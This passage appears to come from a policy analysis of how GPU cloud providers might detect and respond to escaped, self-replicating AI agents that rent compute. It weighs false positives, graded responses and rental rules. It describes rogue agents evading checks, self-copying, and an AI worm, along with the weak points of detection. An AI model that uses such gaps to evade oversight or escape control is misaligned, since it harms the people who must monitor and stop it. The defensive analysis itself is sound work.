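The 20-minute figure comes from banking. US banks must report suspicious transactions to the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). FinCEN's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2020) estimates that a bank spends 20 minutes evaluating an average new case, and another 25 minutes recording its reasons if it decides not to report the case. At 45 minutes each, a GPU cloud that kept similar records would need 3,750 hours for the 5,000 customers.

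Both estimates leave out the work of checking the original alert and gathering information about it. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, included this work in a 2024 letter. It asked 15 banks for the total hours of their reporting staff, divided them by the number of reports filed, and got 21.41 hours per report, compared with FinCEN's latest estimate of 1.98. The institute has a reason to prefer a high figure, because it wants the government to recognise how much the rules cost banks. But its method includes the time staff spend on false alarms, which would be nearly all of the work for a GPU cloud.

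In the illustrative example, spending 20 minutes reviewing each flag would take about 37 hours per rogue agent found. That would be well worth the time if reviewers could recognise a rogue agent when they saw one.

Reviewers at a GPU cloud often couldn't tell whether a flagged customer was a rogue agent, because they would mostly see the same bill, power readings and account details that had caused the flag. Bank staff, by comparison, can look at where the money came from and where it went. Even if the cloud's reviewers recognised all 45 agents and correctly cleared 95% of the 5,000 flagged lawful customers, 250 lawful customers would remain flagged alongside the 45 agents, a precision of 15%.

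### Precision in other industries

GPU clouds don't seem to publish what share of their abuse alerts are correct, but banks have released some figures. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018), 19 banks reported reviewing about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filing over 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or about one for every 25 alerts. Among banks that kept track, a median of 4% of reports led to further questions from law enforcement. These figures suggest that roughly one alert in 600 led to such questions. This is only a rough guide, because several alerts can lead to one report, and the police may find a report useful without contacting the bank.

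The survey also gives figures per customer, which are closer to what a GPU cloud would need. The banks considered about 2.36 million customers high risk. They filed reports on a median of roughly 6% of these customers, and law enforcement followed up on 0.3%. In a separate search for people and companies under sanctions, the median rate of true matches was 0.00004%, or one in 2.5 million.

Banks accept such low precision because the law requires them to look for money laundering. The banks in the survey spent about $2.4 billion on their money-laundering controls and employed more than 14,000 people to run them. GPU clouds have no similar legal duty to look for rogue agents, and little financial reason to do so voluntarily.

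Fraud on cloud platforms is rare too. *Early Detection of Fraud Storms in the Cloud* describes a system for detecting sudden rises in fraudulent use of Microsoft's Azure. The paper says these rises are hard to detect because they are scarce and other unusual events are very common. A search for rogue agents would face the same difficulties, but Microsoft had real cases of fraud to study.

### Lawful customers who lost access

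Automated systems at cloud companies already suspend lawful customers by mistake. A 2019 case at DigitalOcean is the best documented because the company published its own account, *An update on last week's customer shutdown incident*.

On 29 May, a small company called Raisup started ten servers at once on the cloud provider DigitalOcean and ran them at nearly full load. Less than two hours later, DigitalOcean's software for detecting cryptocurrency mining flagged the load, locked the account and switched off the servers. A good payment history would normally have prevented this, but Raisup was using free credit and had none.

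Raisup replied to DigitalOcean within 13 minutes. Twelve hours later, an employee unlocked the account but forgot to mark it as allowed to use so much processing power. When Raisup restarted its servers, the software locked the account again. Raisup waited 29 hours for an answer, and a different employee then refused to restore access, giving as a further reason that Raisup shared a login key with an older account. Raisup's owner complained on Twitter, and DigitalOcean restored the account within four hours. Raisup had access for about three of the 49 hours after the first lock.

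After the software made the first mistake, a person made the worst one. DigitalOcean says most customers who appeal are in fact abusing the service. A reviewer who knows this will expect the next appeal to be dishonest too, and may treat an innocent detail, such as a shared key, as confirmation. DigitalOcean said afterwards that it was considering requiring two people to review an appeal before a final refusal.

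Reviewers would be in the opposite position in a search for rogue agents. Nearly every appeal would come from a lawful customer, so a reviewer who approved every appeal would almost always be right, but would also restore access to every rogue agent that appealed.

Railway, a much larger customer, runs applications for about three million users, partly on servers it rents from Google Cloud. Khanduri and De Arkland (2026) write in *Incident Report* that an automated action at Google wrongly suspended Railway's account on 19 May 2026, along with many others. Google restored access within about ten minutes, but Railway then had to bring back its disks, servers and network one after another, and the outage lasted about eight hours. It also spread to applications on other companies' servers, because Railway's system for directing traffic depended on Google. Railway took responsibility for that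 design.

Google had not publicly explained the suspension when InfoQ's *Google Cloud Suspends Railway's Production Account* (2026) appeared. TechRadar's *'We are livid and still trying to get all the details'* (2026) reports that Google had seen a surge in abuse, especially cryptocurrency mining, and had warned the affected users beforehand, but Railway says in its report that individual customers got no notice. A long payment history evidently didn't protect Railway, which was spending more than $10 million a year with Google. One of Railway's business customers moved to Microsoft's cloud the next day.

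The case also shows that counting flagged customers can understate the harm. In the worked example, Railway would be one of the 5,000.

In November 2026, Google disabled the personal account of Noah Dunnagan, an engineer at Railway. *Google mistook a developer for a bot and locked him out* (El Khyat, 2026) reports that Google's notice suggested a bot might have created the account. *A Google account ban just went viral* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Dunnagan was trying to complete an identity check to use Google's coding agent when he lost access. Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" by systems that look for hijacked accounts, and said such false positives are rare. It restored the account within a day, after millions of people had seen his post about the suspension.

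None of these companies was looking for rogue agents, and three cases are too few to estimate an error rate. The cases are also not typical, because these customers had ways to get attention. Raisup and Dunnagan used social media, and Railway could call its account manager at Google. As Sharma notes, most people in Dunnagan's position have only the appeal form.

### Why the true error rates are unknown

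The false-positive rate is hard to measure on customers known to be lawful, because the customers a provider knows best are established companies with contracts and long payment histories. The test is more likely to flag hobbyists with personal agents, whom the provider hardly knows. A rate measured on the established companies would be too low for the hobbyists.

The provider would also have to test about 33,000 lawful customers without a single flag to be reasonably sure that its false-positive rate was below 0.009%, the rate at which half of the flags in the worked example would be right. That is more than twice the number of active customers Vast.ai had in March. Even Stripe, which has billions of payments to learn from, says in *Payment fraud detection* that its industry finds false positives difficult to measure precisely, because a company doesn't always know whether a payment it declined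 was honest.

Sensitivity is harder to measure. Axelsson, who calls it the detection rate, defines it as what a tester measures on cases already known to be intrusions, and a provider looking for rogue agents has no such cases. It could run its own agents in test accounts and count how many the test flags, but that would only show how well the test finds agents like those. Real rogue agents would be new to the test, which might catch far fewer of them. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier caught every run that used a form of disguise it had been trained on, but only 43% to 87% of runs that used the hardest unfamiliar forms.

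The provider can't work out the base rate from the number of flags either. In the worked example, chance alone would make the number of false alarms vary by about 70 in either direction. The provider wouldn't know its exact false-positive rate, but even if it did, it couldn't distinguish the effect of 45 correct flags from that variation.

Investigating the flagged customers would show how many are lawful only if it produced a clear answer for each one. A customer who ignores every message may be a rogue agent or a person on holiday. If the provider closes the account without finding out which, its fraud software may later treat the closure as proof that the flag was right.

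We can calculate the maximum precision without knowing the sensitivity by assuming the test catches every agent. If 50 of 500,000 customers are rogue agents and the false-positive rate is 1%, the precision can't be higher than 1%. With ten agents, the maximum is 0.2%.

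## What should a provider do with a weak suspicion?

A flagged customer is still probably lawful. In the example of 50 rogue agents among 500,000 customers, the test flagged 45 agents and 5,000 lawful customers, or about 111 lawful customers for each agent. Suspending everyone on the list would cut off all of those lawful customers, but ignoring the list would make the test useless. The provider also has milder options, which harm an innocent customer much less than a suspension does.

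### Weighing the two mistakes

If p is the chance that a customer is a rogue agent, a provider should act when

p × harm prevented > (1 − p) × harm to a lawful customer

The harms differ from one response to another, so the same p can justify one response and rule out another.

Suppose that suspending a rogue agent would prevent $50,000 of damage, and that wrongly suspending a lawful customer would cost that customer $2,000 in lost work. (These figures are invented.) If the provider suspended everyone on its list, then for each rogue agent it would prevent $50,000 of damage but cost 111 lawful customers a total of $222,000.

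The provider could instead ask each flagged customer for proof of identity and give those who don't comply two weeks to move elsewhere. If half of the rogue agents failed the check, it would prevent an average of $25,000 of harm per agent. A lawful customer might spend ten minutes on the check, worth about $8. If 5% of lawful customers couldn't or wouldn't comply, and each would have spent $70 a month for another year, the provider would lose an average of $42 per lawful customer asked. The total is $50 per lawful customer, or $5,550 for all 111, so the request is well worth making.

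| | Request for proof | Suspension |
|---|---|---|
| Harm prevented if the customer is a rogue agent | $25,000 | $50,000 |
| Harm done if the customer is lawful | $50 | $2,000 |
| Lowest p that justifies it | 0.2% | 3.8% |
| p for a flagged customer | 0.9% | 0.9% |

For a customer chosen at random, p is only 0.01%, so on these figures the provider shouldn't ask everyone for proof.

Suspension also has to be better than the milder request, not just better than doing nothing. It prevents $25,000 more harm than the request but costs a lawful customer $1,950 more, which raises the threshold for immediate suspension from 3.8% to 7.2%.

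The result depends heavily on the $50,000 figure. If a rogue agent could do $500 million of damage, then under the simple rule, the provider would have to suspend every customer, flagged or not. One reason to distrust that answer is that only the harm a suspension prevents should count, and that may be very little if the agent can rent a similar card from a competitor the next day.

A rogue agent also mostly harms people other than the provider. An agent that pays its bills brings in perhaps $160 a month, so the provider loses money by finding it. The rule describes what would be best for everyone affected, but a provider might follow it only if it has a legal duty to or fears bad publicity.

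### From closer logging to suspension

The entries in this table are judgements, since no one has tried these steps on a rogue agent.

| Response | Cost to a lawful customer | Effect on a small rogue agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closer logging | Less privacy | None at first, but investigators have a record if a complaint arrives later |
| Spending cap | Delay when the customer suddenly needs more GPUs | Limits growth |
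| Deposit | Money tied up, which is hardest on students | Little, if the agent already has money |
| Question about the workload | A few minutes | Little, because a language model can write a plausible answer |
| Live identity check | Several minutes, or the account if the customer has no suitable document | Could stop an agent that has no person to pass the check for it |
| Human review | None, unless the reviewer makes a mistake | Depends on what the reviewer can see |
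| Suspension | Lost work and time offline | Stops that account, but not copies elsewhere |

A spending cap would do little harm to small customers, because most would never reach it. A cap of $100 a day would allow one H100 or 18 of the cheapest 32 GB cards, but not a server with eight H100s, which costs at least $526 a day. It would not affect an agent that spent only $5.28 a day.

Asking customers what they are running is useful mainly because the provider can check the answer later. If a customer says that it renders video and then downloads a language model, the provider has a reason to ask again. A reviewer who judged the answers by their quality might favour the agents, because language models write fluent, detailed answers, while a busy hobbyist may reply "testing stuff".

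Human review works better after a request for proof than before it. In the example, about 250 lawful customers and 22 rogue agents would fail to provide proof, so about one in twelve of the accounts left to review would belong to a rogue agent. At 20 minutes each, staff could review those 272 accounts in about 90 hours, compared with nearly 1,700 hours for the original list.

The harm a suspension does depends on how the provider carries it out. Pausing a machine and keeping its disk does less damage than deleting the machine. A day's notice lets a lawful customer save work, but it also gives a rogue agent time to leave.

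Companies that sell access to AI models already use graded responses. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, reports that Anthropic's usage policy sets out steps from slowing a customer's access to suspending and then ending it. Such a company can read the prompts, so it often has much better evidence than a GPU cloud when it escalates.

Plans for far worse emergencies have a similar structure. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts with closer monitoring and targeted isolation when an AI system deliberately undermines human control. The next step is to deny it computing power, and the last resort is to shut down power supplies. The plan doesn't cover detection and verification, which are most of the difficulty for a GPU cloud provider.

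### Current practice and the missing number

Even the largest clouds do only basic identity checks, for billing purposes, according to a March 2026 study of highly autonomous cyber-capable agents. They verify a card or bank account, and business customers also supply registration details such as a tax number. Fraud teams ask for more proof from accounts with middling risk scores. When DigitalOcean's software mistook Raisup for a cryptocurrency miner, it locked the account without first asking for more proof.

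GPU clouds don't appear to publish how many lawful customers leave when asked for more proof, so the 5% in the example is a guess. The conclusion doesn't depend on it much, because with the other figures unchanged, asking flagged customers for more proof would be worthwhile until about 26% of the lawful ones left.

A provider could measure this itself by choosing a few thousand customers at random, asking half of them for proof and comparing how many in each half were still renting three months later. The sample should include many new and small customers, since the detection test is likely to flag such customers.

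### When a tip-off arrives

Outside information can help far more than better measurements of the same GPU, because the provider may learn from it which customers to look at.

Suppose a developer warns GPU clouds that one of its agents escaped on Tuesday. The agent's logs show it preparing to rent a server and download the 4-bit version of GLM-5.2, a 377 GB model that would fit on eight H100s. Billing data show which customers started a large enough server on Tuesday or Wednesday, and flow records show which of those servers then received a download of about that size. Suppose 200 of the 500,000 customers match.

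If there is a 50% chance that the agent carried out its plan, each of the 200 customers has a 0.25% chance of being the agent, compared with 0.01% for a customer chosen at random. If the costs are the same as before, that is just enough to justify asking all 200 for proof.

The provider could also run its test on just 200 customers instead of 500,000. The test would still catch 90% of rogue agents and flag 1% of lawful customers, so it would flag about two lawful customers in this group. A flagged customer would have an 18% chance of being the agent, well above the 7.2% threshold for immediate suspension.

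These figures cover the whole market, so a provider with a dozen of the 200 would probably find nothing. The search works only if most providers receive the warning and act on it. The March 2026 study predicts that evidence about autonomous agents will be spread across so many companies and countries that no single company or country can recognise the threat. It proposes a clearinghouse to combine their reports.

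The warning also has to arrive in time. OpenAI's agents began attacking Hugging Face on 9 July 2026, and OpenAI's staff didn't connect the attack to them until 20 July. If the agent never belonged to a developer that monitored it, there may be no warning.

An abuse complaint points to a single customer, because the victim can usually give the address of the machine that attacked it. Most complaints probably concern human criminals or hijacked accounts, so a complaint by itself is weak evidence of a rogue agent. But if the provider's logs confirm the attack, the provider can stop the machine without first determining whether a person, a lawful agent or a rogue agent was responsible.

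A link to a confirmed case is usually the strongest tip-off, such as a match to the recovered harness file, which only one lawful customer in a million had. A shared wallet may be nearly as good. A shared internet address is much weaker, because thousands of people may connect through the same proxy.

Tip-offs could also come from the public or from decoys. For *Signals in the Noise* (March 2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 experts about finding AI systems outside human control. They give high priority to conversations that users publish because an AI system behaved deceptively or manipulatively. They also suggest decoys, including fake marketplaces for computing power, to attract agents and record what they do. Neither method would be likely to catch an agent that quietly earns money by translating documents, unless it looked for a new server and found a decoy.

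### What growth would reveal

An agent with 100 copies on 32 GB cards would spend about $16,000 a month. If each copy had a 5% chance per month of attracting a complaint or a serious investigation, a single copy would last 20 months on average. Assuming those chances are independent, the chance that all 100 would get through one month is 0.6%. An investigator who found one copy could look for other accounts with the same wallet, device fingerprint or unusual files.

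Large servers are easier to search than small ones because fewer customers rent them. An agent that moved from one 32 GB card to eight B300s would also increase its daily bill from $5.28 to about $2,080. A provider might well want to talk to a customer spending that much, even if it barely checks customers who rent a single small card.

Some of this is based on experience. Fraud teams already link accounts that share a card or device, and in Palisade's test, a small model copied itself between poorly defended machines.

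It is conjecture that a rogue agent would want to grow and that its copies would share something a provider could trace. The 5% figure is invented, and the independence assumption could be wrong in either direction. Copies that do similar work might all avoid attention for the same reason, or one discovery might expose them all. Lawful agents can also look alike, because thousands of hobbyists install the same version of OpenClaw from the same guide.

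Bollinger and colleagues consider unexpected connections and replication across machines a valuable sign of lost control. They think this sign is hard to observe from public information, but much easier to observe with a regulator's access to private records. They know of no confirmed cases, so their methods are untested on real ones. They consider traffic to the companies that serve AI models the most reliable place to look, because so much advanced AI runs on a few large clouds. That traffic could reveal an agent that buys its model's output from one of those companies, but an agent that runs Qwen on its own rented GPU doesn't produce any.

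Small secret data centres are also harder to find than large ones. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that satellites reliably find sites that use more than 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s, but may miss smaller ones. It concludes that the search for hidden chips becomes unmanageable as the computing power needed for a violation falls. The analysis leaves out consumer GPUs, so it doesn't cover the cheapest hardware a rogue agent could use.

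### Could governments restrict rental itself?

If providers can't identify a rogue agent, governments might try to make it hard to rent GPUs without proof of identity. Researchers debated this in the comments on *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 31 May 2024), a post that called for a treaty to prevent the spread of self-replicating AI.

Richard Ngo doubted that such agents were a serious threat by themselves, because they would have to keep escaping attempts to shut them down while using far less computing power than the leading AI companies. He accepted that it would be hard to stop them from making money through crime, but thought it was "relatively easy to stop" them from paying for computing power. He also argued that a world able to agree on a big slowdown in AI development could agree to restrict rogue agents too.

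Ryan Greenblatt replied that this would mean controlling who buys or rents servers with eight H100s, which he thought could be quite difficult. Hjalmar Wijk agreed, citing the many untracked GPUs around the world and the minimal checks on people who rent them. Another participant said they had rented three eight-H100 servers the week before without any identity check.

Wijk and Ngo disagreed less than these remarks suggest. Wijk thought governments could keep rogue agents out of most of the world's GPU supply and limit their scale, but he doubted that anyone could shut down every one. Ngo was mainly concerned with agents that grow large enough to matter, and he expected them to become easier to detect and stop as they grew.

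Greenblatt's argument has become stronger since 2024 where small agents are concerned. He was thinking of a large model that might need eight or more of these servers, but Qwen3.8-27B fits on one 32 GB card. To reach an agent on that card, the rules would have to apply in nearly every country and cover hobbyists who spend $70 a month.

Ngo's argument is still strong when applied to larger operations. Eight-GPU servers have far fewer sellers and customers than single cards do, and a $16,000 monthly bill gives a provider a reason to find out who is paying. Even a restriction that some rogue agents evade might limit their number and size, which could matter a great deal if the danger comes mainly from large numbers of them.

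Existing proposals differ in whether they would affect small customers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would require identity checks only for customers above a set amount of computing power. The survey *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes a plan by Egan and Heim for providers to count each customer's chip-hours and raise a warning as the total approaches a limit. One card running all month uses 730 chip-hours, and even an H100 would need thousands of years to reach the training threshold in Executive Order 14110. The survey also notes that a customer refused by one provider can divide its work among several others.

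*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) comes closer to covering small customers. It suggests strong identity checks, or proof that the customer is human, at cloud providers, financial services and online work platforms. Checks in all three places might stop an agent that got past one of them. But proof of humanity, like a passport check at sign-up, doesn't show that anyone is still supervising the agent later.

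Restrictions on renting GPUs would not cover stolen computing power. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) tested an experimental worm that runs an open-weight model on the machines it breaks into, so it needs no account with a GPU cloud.

### Customer checks designed for agents

The March 2026 study concerns agents that could carry out cyberattacks for weeks or months without human supervision. It covers agents that people use as weapons and agents that have escaped their operators. One of its seven recommendations is stronger control over access to computing power, money and AI models, including customer checks adapted to AI agents. Besides establishing who a person is, as ordinary checks do, these would verify who deployed an agent, whether anyone had tampered with it, and whether it was acting in the deployer's interest.

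*Agent-to-Agent Finance* (2026) describes a more detailed version called "Know Your Agent". A business would ask which legal person is responsible for an agent, what the agent can do, and how much it may spend. It would also want a human owner who can pause the agent, and evidence linking each action to a user's instruction. The checks would continue after sign-up because agents can change their tools or models. Ongoing checks suit a GPU cloud well, since an agent may lose its owner long after opening an account.

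The table applies the March 2026 proposals to a customer that rents one 32 GB card and runs its own model.

| Proposal | Would it reach this customer? |
|---|---|
| Verify who deployed the agent | Yes, if the check has no minimum spend and the provider knows that the customer is an agent |
| Let only registered agents open financial accounts or make large payments | Possibly when it opens an account, but $160 a month is too small to count as a large payment |
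| Require more proof from customers of closed AI models | No, because it runs an open-weight model |
| Slow down or suspend accounts, and cut the power in serious cases | Only after someone has linked the account to harmful activity |

The first proposal is the most promising, but a rogue agent could sign up as if it were a person and get the ordinary check for humans. To prevent this, the provider would have to require every customer to name an accountable person, whether or not the customer admitted to using an agent. That would be much the same as a general identity check and would burden lawful customers just as much.

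The study also classes account suspension as a lower-cost response that providers can use at early signs of an attack. Suspension costs the provider little and is reasonable when there is good evidence against a particular account. When a customer has a 0.9% chance of being a rogue agent, it mostly harms people like Raisup's owner.

According to the study, its measures probably won't cover everything. In its assessment, large decentralised computing markets would be more likely than small ones to follow new rules, and restricting computing power may become less effective as agents need less of it. Such restrictions may already be less effective for a model that fits on a $160-a-month card.
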